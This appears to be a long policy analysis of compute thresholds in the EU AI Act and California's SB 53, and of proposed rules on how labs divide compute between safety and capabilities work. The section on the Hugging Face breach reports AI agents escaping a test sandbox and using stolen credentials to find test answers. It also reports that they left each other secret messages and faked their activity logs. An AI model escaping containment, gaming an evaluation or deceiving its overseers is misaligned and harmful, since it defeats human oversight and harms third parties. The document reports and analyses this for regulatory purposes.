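The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed number of operations would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

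If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, it uses a default value. The default is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 operations modifying a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold for becoming a provider is 2 × 10^25, and it stays below that. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, and the company becomes a provider. The default is stricter for any original model above 10^25, so the modifier has a good reason to find out the real number. It may depend on another company to disclose that number, as American solar developers did when they needed their suppliers' costs.

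A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach a third at present and says the rule is mainly for the future. Whether the rule applies also depends on who modifies the model. When the original provider or someone acting on its behalf trains a model further, that compute counts toward the original total. When customers fine-tune a model through the provider's own service, the Commission decides case by case who has modified it, and control over the model's parameters may be an important factor.

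### How many models will cross the line

A fixed threshold covers more models as developers get more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models worldwide will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 operations. In April 2025, when the paper was written, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26.

They first estimated how fast the total computing power used for AI would grow. A recent forecast put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while training compute had historically grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which produced an estimate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computing power to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

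They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data for 2017 to 2023, each group of models ten times as large as those in the group below received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so the groups contained about the same number of models. As the largest models grow, a new group forms at the top and another group rises above the fixed threshold.

The forecast also depends on how much of a year's training compute the largest model uses. If it uses half, less remains for other large models than if it uses a twentieth. Kumar and Manning therefore ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for this share, the growth rate and the split between large and small models. The table shows their median forecasts for the total number of models by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

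| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median projected count of models above 10^25 rises by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028. When Kumar and Manning applied the same method to 2020 through 2023, all the actual counts fell within their projected ranges. This only modestly supports the method, because they had used data from those years to build the model and had very few years to work with. Their database covers only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

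The EU will regulate fewer models than exist worldwide, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe and the Act may not treat every image or video model as general-purpose. The forecast is therefore a better guide to the direction and speed of growth than to the number of notifications the Commission will receive.

If the threshold moved with the largest model instead, a regulator could plan for a fairly steady workload. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one, with no upward trend from 2025 to 2028. Their range is wide, at 6 to 35 models.

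The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which the Commission says does not refer to a fixed level of capability. The standard therefore moves as models improve. Over time, more models will exceed 10^25 operations without being among the most advanced, and their providers will have stronger grounds to contest the presumption. If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25, it may have to decide many of these challenges one by one.

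Raising the line would reduce that work but could exempt dangerous models that aren't the most advanced. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the largest models.

### Computing after training

The count leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Ansari compared thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all applied only to training.

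The example model performs about 140 billion operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10^13. If the model first reasons at length and writes 50,000 tokens, the answer takes at least 7 × 10^15 operations, a hundred times as many. The longer process may give a much better answer, but the training total stays at 1.03 × 10^25.

Counting all the compute used to answer requests would not solve this, because the total measures how much a model is used rather than how capable it is. If customers generated a trillion tokens a day, the example model would perform another 10^25 operations in about 71 days. Compute per answer would be a better measure of capability, but it varies between requests, and the provider may not know it before release.

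The rule does count some computing of this kind, including the operations a developer uses to run a model that produces private training data. The Commission can also consider how a model performs with tools or extra reasoning when it reviews a challenge or designates a model below the line. Models that the count misses, and capable models trained with less compute, can therefore still come under the Act.

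### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

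Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will be above the line by the end of 2026, or about two per person in the unit, although the EU will not regulate all 77.

On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then.

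No public case has yet depended on how training compute is counted. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the new enforcement powers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Both companies' leading models are presumably far above 10^25, so neither has much to gain from disputing the count.

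Disputes are more likely to involve developers near the line, and the Commission would then need to check their figures. Uuk describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. The Commission can already demand the records behind an estimate, but it would need people who can tell whether a utilisation figure of 40% is plausible.

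## California's 10^26 line: powerful models below the threshold

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of these models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. By the end of that year, it was clear that developers could build some of the world's most capable models with less compute than the law's threshold.

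### A compute test and a revenue test

SB 53 applies to "frontier models". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Unlike the EU's count, the definition does not mention synthetic data.

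A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | yes | yes |
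| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used internally | no | yes |

The revenue test affects only how much a covered developer has to do. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have none of these duties if it had trained each of its models with 9 × 10^25 operations. A company covered because of one large model doesn't have to report incidents involving its smaller ones, although the law encourages it to.

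The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains that the two tests are meant to cover the largest developers and riskiest models while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. Earlier drafts covered more. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers made these changes, among others:

- They removed the attorney general's power to update, by regulation, which developers the law covers.
- They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
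- They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.
- They excluded general-purpose models below the compute threshold.
- They limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The first change makes the 10^26 figure hard to correct, because changing it under SB 53 takes a new law. Instead of the attorney general changing the definitions, the California Department of Technology now reviews them every year and sends recommendations to the Legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it asks for public comments on all three definitions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year.

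Lawmakers knew the threshold might not remain adequate. A finding in *California SB 53* (2025) says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. The finding doesn't mention frontier models that use less compute.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test ran on an isolated system whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they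 reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face and look for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part.

At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

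| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
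| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Took place during an evaluation |

The fourth row is debatable. Mission Local cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. A regulator could therefore have argued that the exception did not apply, but would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

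Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave a different explanation in a December statement, saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the breach outside the rules. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both explanations could be right. If OpenAI had trained the models with less than 10^26 operations, it would not have had to report any incident involving them, however serious. But AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and the emergency office's explanation was about the type of incident. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

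If so, a lower compute threshold would not have made the breach reportable. Requiring some types of incidents to be reported only if they cause harm probably mattered more. Before Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacking.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and later asked California to strengthen SB 53. In November the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

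The state published a report with proposed changes two days later. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists broader incident reporting, independent safety testing, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these recommendations gives a compute figure. The state would also set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would make the 10^26 line irrelevant to those standards. But a bill would have to define an AI company, and lawmakers might well use a size test to define it.

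### What a developer loses by using less compute

The argument by Heim and Koessler that a developer can't cut training compute without getting a weaker model rests on scaling laws. These relate compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the relationship as a power law. In its simplest form,

L = k × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

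Suppose α is 0.05 and a developer halves a planned run from 2 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 to avoid the threshold. The loss rises by about 3.5%, which is more significant than it sounds because lowering loss takes so much compute. With the same α, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Heim and Koessler contrast compute with a test score, which a developer might be able to lower without making the model much less capable.

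The argument depends on the algorithm staying the same. A better algorithm lowers k, so the developer needs fewer operations to reach the same loss. If a new method is three times as efficient, a run of 7 × 10^25 operations matches an old run of 2.1 × 10^26, and the new model falls below California's line while being as capable as the old one. Heim and Koessler expected such progress to weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually.

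Later training also weakens the link between compute and capability. In 2024 it usually took about 1% as many operations as pre-training, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements could raise capabilities as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 1% for later training. California counts both, but the total of about 9.1 × 10^25 is still below the line. On those estimates, matching the model by pre-training alone would take 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 operations. Later training probably takes a larger share of compute now, but counting its operations still doesn't measure how much it improves a model.

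### Claude models below the line

McCandlish's statement gave the first clear evidence of how many powerful models fell below the threshold. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms rather than just more compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he has since clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training. It is therefore close to the total that California counts.

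Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line. He had earlier guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for its Claude Opus 4 models, but now thought that some of them were probably below 10^26. If so, his guess was at least three times too high for those models. Lawmakers had little more than such guesses to go on when they chose the threshold in 2025.

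Pretraining loss captures some of the progress that a compute count misses, because loss falls when a developer finds a better algorithm as well as when it uses more compute. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss trend since GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's curve in response, and loss falls over time in both. The curves alone don't show how much of the decline came from better algorithms and how much from more compute.

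Even pretraining loss does not measure all of the progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

None of this contradicts Heim and Koessler's main argument, which assumes a fixed algorithm. But their expectation of gradual change looks less reliable, especially if McCandlish is right that algorithmic progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research.

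### Efficiency or avoidance?

There is no evidence that Anthropic kept its models below 10^26 to avoid SB 53. Compute is expensive, so developers have reason to use less of it even without a threshold. The law mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents, which is also a light burden compared with the cost of selling a weaker model. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has since asked for a lower threshold. McCandlish said that publishing the compute figures would hurt the company competitively, but that the issue had become too important to keep them secret.

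If developers were avoiding the line, we would expect models to bunch just below it, as American film distributors bunched at the British quota. McCandlish's remark that some models used considerably less than 10^26 suggests that Anthropic's models aren't bunched there. A proper test would need compute totals for individual models from several developers. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report totals for models below the line, so the state may not have the data to detect bunching.

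The closest parallel among the trade cases is NAFTA's list of traced car parts, which went out of date without any false reporting. Auditing developers' compute records would confirm that a model was trained with less than 10^26 operations, but not whether it is dangerous. Newsom had similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

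### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which he considered reasonable. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

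David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10^25 line would impose costs on smaller developers. Large companies could absorb these costs more easily, which would give them an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the proposed line was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models.

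McCandlish's figures, published four days later, suggest a much smaller gap. They don't directly contradict Sacks, because the largest models may well have used around 10^27 operations. But if some frontier models used fewer than 10^26, the proposed line is less than a factor of ten below them, and a line set with 10^27 in mind would miss them.

Sacks has a stronger point about cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, compared with $70 million for 10^26. They also cited a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the smaller run may now cost about half as much, which many startups could afford.

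A revenue test can protect most of them. California's Assembly first added a revenue threshold, which was $100 million at the time, to avoid overburdening small startups, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The table shows how SB 53 would treat three invented companies if lawmakers lowered the compute line and changed nothing else.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Largest model | Duties now | Duties with a 10^25 line |
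|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small startup | $20 million | 3 × 10^25 | none | basic |
| Established AI company | $10 billion | 8 × 10^25 | none | full |
| New research company with no products | none | 2 × 10^26 | basic | basic |

The startup would have to publish basic facts about its new models and report critical incidents, but it would not need a plan for catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could exempt it from those duties too by applying the lower threshold only to large developers, which appears to be what Anthropic proposes. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a rule without a revenue test.

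As the last row shows, revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of risk. A company with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a very capable model and still have only the basic duties.

Moving the line once would also help only for a while. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year.

| Years from now | Operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 today |
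|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After a little more than two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations without reaching even the lower line. The real rate may differ, but at any rate close to this one, a fixed threshold needs regular updates.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 inspired both. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

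CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press found that New York lawmakers had largely kept stiff fines in their bill and had also covered models derived from the most advanced ones. Covering derived models addresses a weakness of compute thresholds, because a small model that learns from a large one can be very capable for the number of operations used to train it.

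The state laws may also shape federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a leading AI developer's proposal, published in June, for Congress to write the three states' approach into federal law and then override the states' rules. If Congress also copied California's fixed number, no state could lower it, and changing it would take another act of Congress unless the law gave an agency that power.

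## Limits on the share of compute: safety pledges and a California bill

SB 53 counts the computing power used for a single model, but some pledges and proposed rules apply to a share of all the computing power a company uses. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new superalignment effort. Superalignment was its term for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

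### What OpenAI promised

Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing. But the words "secured to date" fixed the denominator at July 2023, so anything the company acquired later would not increase the amount it had promised. OpenAI didn't say how much it had secured, whether that included chips ordered but not yet received, or how it would spread the 20% over four years.

Suppose a company had 100,000 chips on the day of such a pledge and its fleet then tripled every year. On a generous reading, the safety team gets 20,000 chips for all four years. On a less generous one, it gets a fifth of one year of the original fleet's computing output, spread over four years, or 5,000 chips on average.

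| Year | Company's chips | Team's share, generous reading | Team's share, stingy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300,000 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900,000 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On either reading, the company could keep its pledge and still use more than 99% of its chips for other things in the final year. It could also give the team almost nothing for three years and catch up in the fourth, so no one could be sure it had broken the pledge until July 2027.

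OpenAI also never said exactly which research counted toward the 20%. It described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, so filtering harmful answers presumably didn't count.

The team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it. That month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts agree with Leike's, but neither the former staff nor OpenAI gave figures at the time.

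Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer, after several US senators asked about the pledge, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the previous July, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

This was a different promise. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include product filters and routine testing, which would make 20% easier to reach. Altman also left out "secured to date". If he meant 20% of OpenAI's current computing, the amount promised had grown a great deal. Without definitions or totals, outsiders couldn't tell whether the new promise was easier or harder to meet than the old one.

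If Fortune's sources were right, the problem was mostly that OpenAI failed to deliver the compute it had pledged, not that it gamed the percentage. The vague wording mattered because it left the two sides with no agreed test of whether OpenAI had met the pledge.

### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would put shares of compute into California law. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which draws on the senator's press release, describes four main parts:

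- Large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers.
- Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- The bill would cap the computing used to build more capable systems.
- The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could require a minimum share for risk mitigation.

The office could also set compute limits and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make certain findings and consider less burdensome options.

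Press accounts of the bill differ on several points, including its name. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the Frontier AI Safety Act and mentions only the disclosure of computing for safety research.

The more important difference is whether the cap would bind every covered company from the start. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a standing limit on the share of computing that companies could devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The emergency services office would review the limit every quarter. A report the next day, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes limits that the office could impose only after certain findings, and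 so might never impose.

The accounts also differ on what the cap would cover. A limit on building "more capable systems" would apply to most of a lab's research, while a limit on AI that improves AI would apply only to a part that is hard to separate once researchers use AI for ordinary programming.

None of these accounts gives a percentage for the cap or the minimum. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring the bill. The Legislature has not yet considered the proposal, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

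### One lab, several percentages

Suppose a lab uses 50 units of computing for customers, 40 for research and 10 for safety. Safety is 10% of the total and 20% of the computing that doesn't serve customers. If the lab relabels five research units as safety, safety's share of the non-customer computing rises to 30%, although no computation has changed.

The table starts from the original figures each time.

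| Change | Safety as share of total | Safety as share of non-customer computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Lab relabels 5 research units as safety | 15% | 30% |
| Lab replaces 5 research units with new safety work | 15% | 30% |
| Lab counts 5 units of customer misuse filters as safety | 15% | 27.3% |
| An affiliate outside the count takes over 10 research units | 11.1% | 25% |
| Customer use grows by 50 units | 6.7% | 20% |

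The second and third rows of figures are identical, but only the third describes a lab that does more safety work. The published percentages don't show the difference, so an auditor would have to look at the jobs the lab ran.

Counting the filters may be perfectly reasonable, since they do reduce risk. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for measuring these shares, give them a category of their own. In their sample disclosure, an invented company uses its computing as follows:

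| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

This company could say that 4% of its computing goes to safety research, or that 8% goes to safety if it counts the filters. If it also leaves idle chips and customer service out of the denominator, the figure rises to 11.1%. All three are honest descriptions of the same company. Readers can work out whichever figure they want from a full breakdown, but not from a single headline percentage like OpenAI's.

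### Training that serves two purposes

Much safety work also makes a model more useful. For example, when companies train a model on human ratings of its answers, it learns both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions. This all happens in one training run on the same chips, so measuring the compute used cannot show how much of it was for safety.

Suppose eight of the lab's 40 research units are joint training of this kind. If none of it counts as safety, the safety share of non-customer computing is 20%. If half counts, the share is 28%, and if all of it counts, 36%. Honda and US Customs had a similar dispute over which factory overheads counted as part of making a car, but they could refer to a definition in the treaty.

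Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply, but they think the exact line doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use computing outside the category to make its models much more capable.

That rule makes sense for a cap on capabilities research because it makes the loophole smaller, but it works less well for a minimum safety share. A lab might get no credit for some of its most useful safety work, and might prefer research that counts toward the minimum over research that helps more. If joint training counted against a cap, a lab would also have a reason to do less of it. Labs could instead report joint work as a fourth category, so that the state could see how large it was before deciding how to treat it.

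### Whose computing, and over what period

Leaving rented chips or an affiliate out of the count changes a compute share. In the table, moving research to an affiliate raises the safety share even though the group does the same research. A regulator can deal with this by counting the whole corporate group and all the chips it rents. Internal prices, which complicate content percentages, don't matter here because the share is measured in chip time, not money.

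Purchases from other AI companies are harder to classify. If one lab pays to use another's model for its research, the seller records the compute as serving customers, and the buyer may not record it at all. Lifland (2026) raises this problem in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* for rules that delay a company's internal use of new models. An auditor would need to check that the company wasn't getting the same research done through commercially available models, whether its own or a competitor's.

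Companies that use different kinds of chips also have to choose how to add them up. Suppose a lab's safety team uses 10 chip-hours on A100s and everyone else uses 90 on H100s. Safety gets 10% of the chip-hours. But an A100 has 0.32 of an H100's total processing performance, so safety's share is 3.4% when measured in H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios along with the results.

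The averaging period also matters. If a lab does most of its safety testing just before a release, safety might take 20% of its computing in one month and 5% in each of the next two. The lab would meet a 10% minimum averaged over the quarter but miss a monthly one twice. This pattern could be innocent, so a long averaging period is fairer for a minimum. It is riskier for a cap on self-improving AI. A lab that stayed at 20% for two months could go to 80% in the third and still average 40%, and the state may be worried about exactly this kind of short burst of rapid progress. Becker's bill calls for monthly reports, while Dean and Larsen suggest one every two weeks. Frequent reports would show a burst even if the limit applied to a longer average.

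### When customers change the limit

In the last row of the lab's table, safety work stays at ten units, but its share of the total falls from 10% to 6.7% because customers are using the product more. Carmakers rarely have this problem. To get back to 10%, the lab would need about 15.6 units of safety work. That increase may be fair if more customers mean more risk. If the state wants steady research on future models, it would make more sense to leave the compute used to serve customers out of the denominator.

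A cap works the other way, allowing more research as customer use grows. Suppose the state limits research to 40% of total computing, and the lab is exactly at the limit, with 40 units of research, 50 of customer use and 10 of safety. If customer use doubles to 100 units, the lab can increase its research to about 73 units without exceeding the cap. A new lab with 40 units of research, 10 of safety and no customers would be at 80%, twice the limit, although it does only as much research as the first lab did originally. Similarly, under the US limits on where cloud companies could put their chips, a company could build more in restricted countries by growing at home.

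Growth in total computing can also undo a cap. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown in which capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while customers get 51%. (The 66% includes the customer traffic later used for training.) For a company with 100 units of computing, that is a drop from 66 units to 20. But if the company's total then triples, 20% of it is 60 units, almost as much as before the slowdown. A state that wanted to hold research down would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount directly. This is probably the best argument for letting the emergency services office revise the cap every quarter.

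The simplest compute share rule avoids most of these disputes by allowing almost no use of compute except serving customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for running finished models. An auditor would have fewer borderline projects to classify, but the rule would also stop safety research that requires training models, unless it included an exception.

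### What an auditor would have to check

Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the company used its disclosed computing as it claims and that it has no undisclosed computing. An accurate breakdown of 80% of a company's chips is of little use if the other 20% are in an unreported data centre.

Dean and Larsen propose that a company first log every job, recording the type of chip, the hours and who ran it, plus the code and data for research jobs. Software and people would then classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the result. Every report would include short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

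Such a sample would be good at catching large-scale relabelling. In the lab that relabelled five units, a third of the 15 "safety" units are really research, so the chance that 30 random picks would all miss them is (2/3)^30, or about one in 190,000. If only 5% of the safety computing were mislabelled, the chance of missing it would be 0.95^30, or about 21%. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which may be hard with joint training.

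Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to evade it. They believe that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. If they mean 6% of all computing, an audit could easily confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but it couldn't reliably show whether a lab had met a 10% safety minimum. A cap on a large category would therefore be easier to enforce than a minimum for a small one.

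They also warn that a company could misclassify work or leave out outside computing without anyone deliberately lying. A research manager who believes a project is mainly about safety will label it that way, especially if the lab is short of its minimum. They want companies to publish the figures first in the safety frameworks SB 53 requires, then as soon as possible in documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports.

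### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters can accept most of these problems and still want the reports. The public knows very little about how AI companies divide their compute, so even a rough audited breakdown would be an improvement. If OpenAI had published one every month from July 2023, the dispute over its 20% pledge would have been about definitions, and people outside the company could have judged it.

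Lifland wants AI development to slow down, and argues that nearly every way to slow it, short of switching off the chips, depends on knowing what the chips are doing. For example, a rule that delays training runs requires someone to check that no run is taking place on unreported machines. He would also limit research computing, because he thinks that delaying only training runs would let better algorithms accumulate unused and cause a sudden jump when training resumed. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

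The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on wanting a slowdown. A company's percentages can reveal a trend even if its definitions are debatable, as long as it uses the same ones every month. Comparing companies is harder, because each may treat filters, idle chips and joint training differently. Dean and Larsen also expect disclosure to help inside the companies, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure that what they signed was true.

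Reporting alone also gives companies less reason to distort their figures than a limit would. Once the state sets a minimum or a cap, every borderline project becomes worth arguing about. Even without a limit, companies would have some reason to label projects generously from the start in order to look responsible, as Altman's wording of the OpenAI pledge suggests.

Labs could fairly object that rivals could learn from a monthly breakdown when a lab was shifting its effort toward a new model. Publishing percentages without totals would protect some of this information, but the public then couldn't see whether a lab's research share fell because it did less research or only because it had more customers. The auditor or the state would therefore still need the totals.

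## Which metric designs resist manipulation

Whether a government asks for a report or sets a limit, it needs a number that firms can't easily alter without changing what they do. The table compares how the earlier rules fared. "Restructuring" here means a lawful change in what a firm makes, buys or sells.

| Rule | What changed | Type of change | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% content for Honda's Civics | Honda and US Customs counted overheads and engines differently | Accounting | NAFTA's net cost formula and list of traced parts | The list went out of date |
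| NAFTA's parts list | Cars gained parts that were not on the list | Drift | USMCA largely dropped tracing and raised the minimum to 75% | A dispute over roll-up; more carmakers paid the tariff |
| China-ASEAN content rules | Some exporters' import prices fell | Accounting or cheaper sourcing | Existing arm's-length rules | Hard to check across borders |
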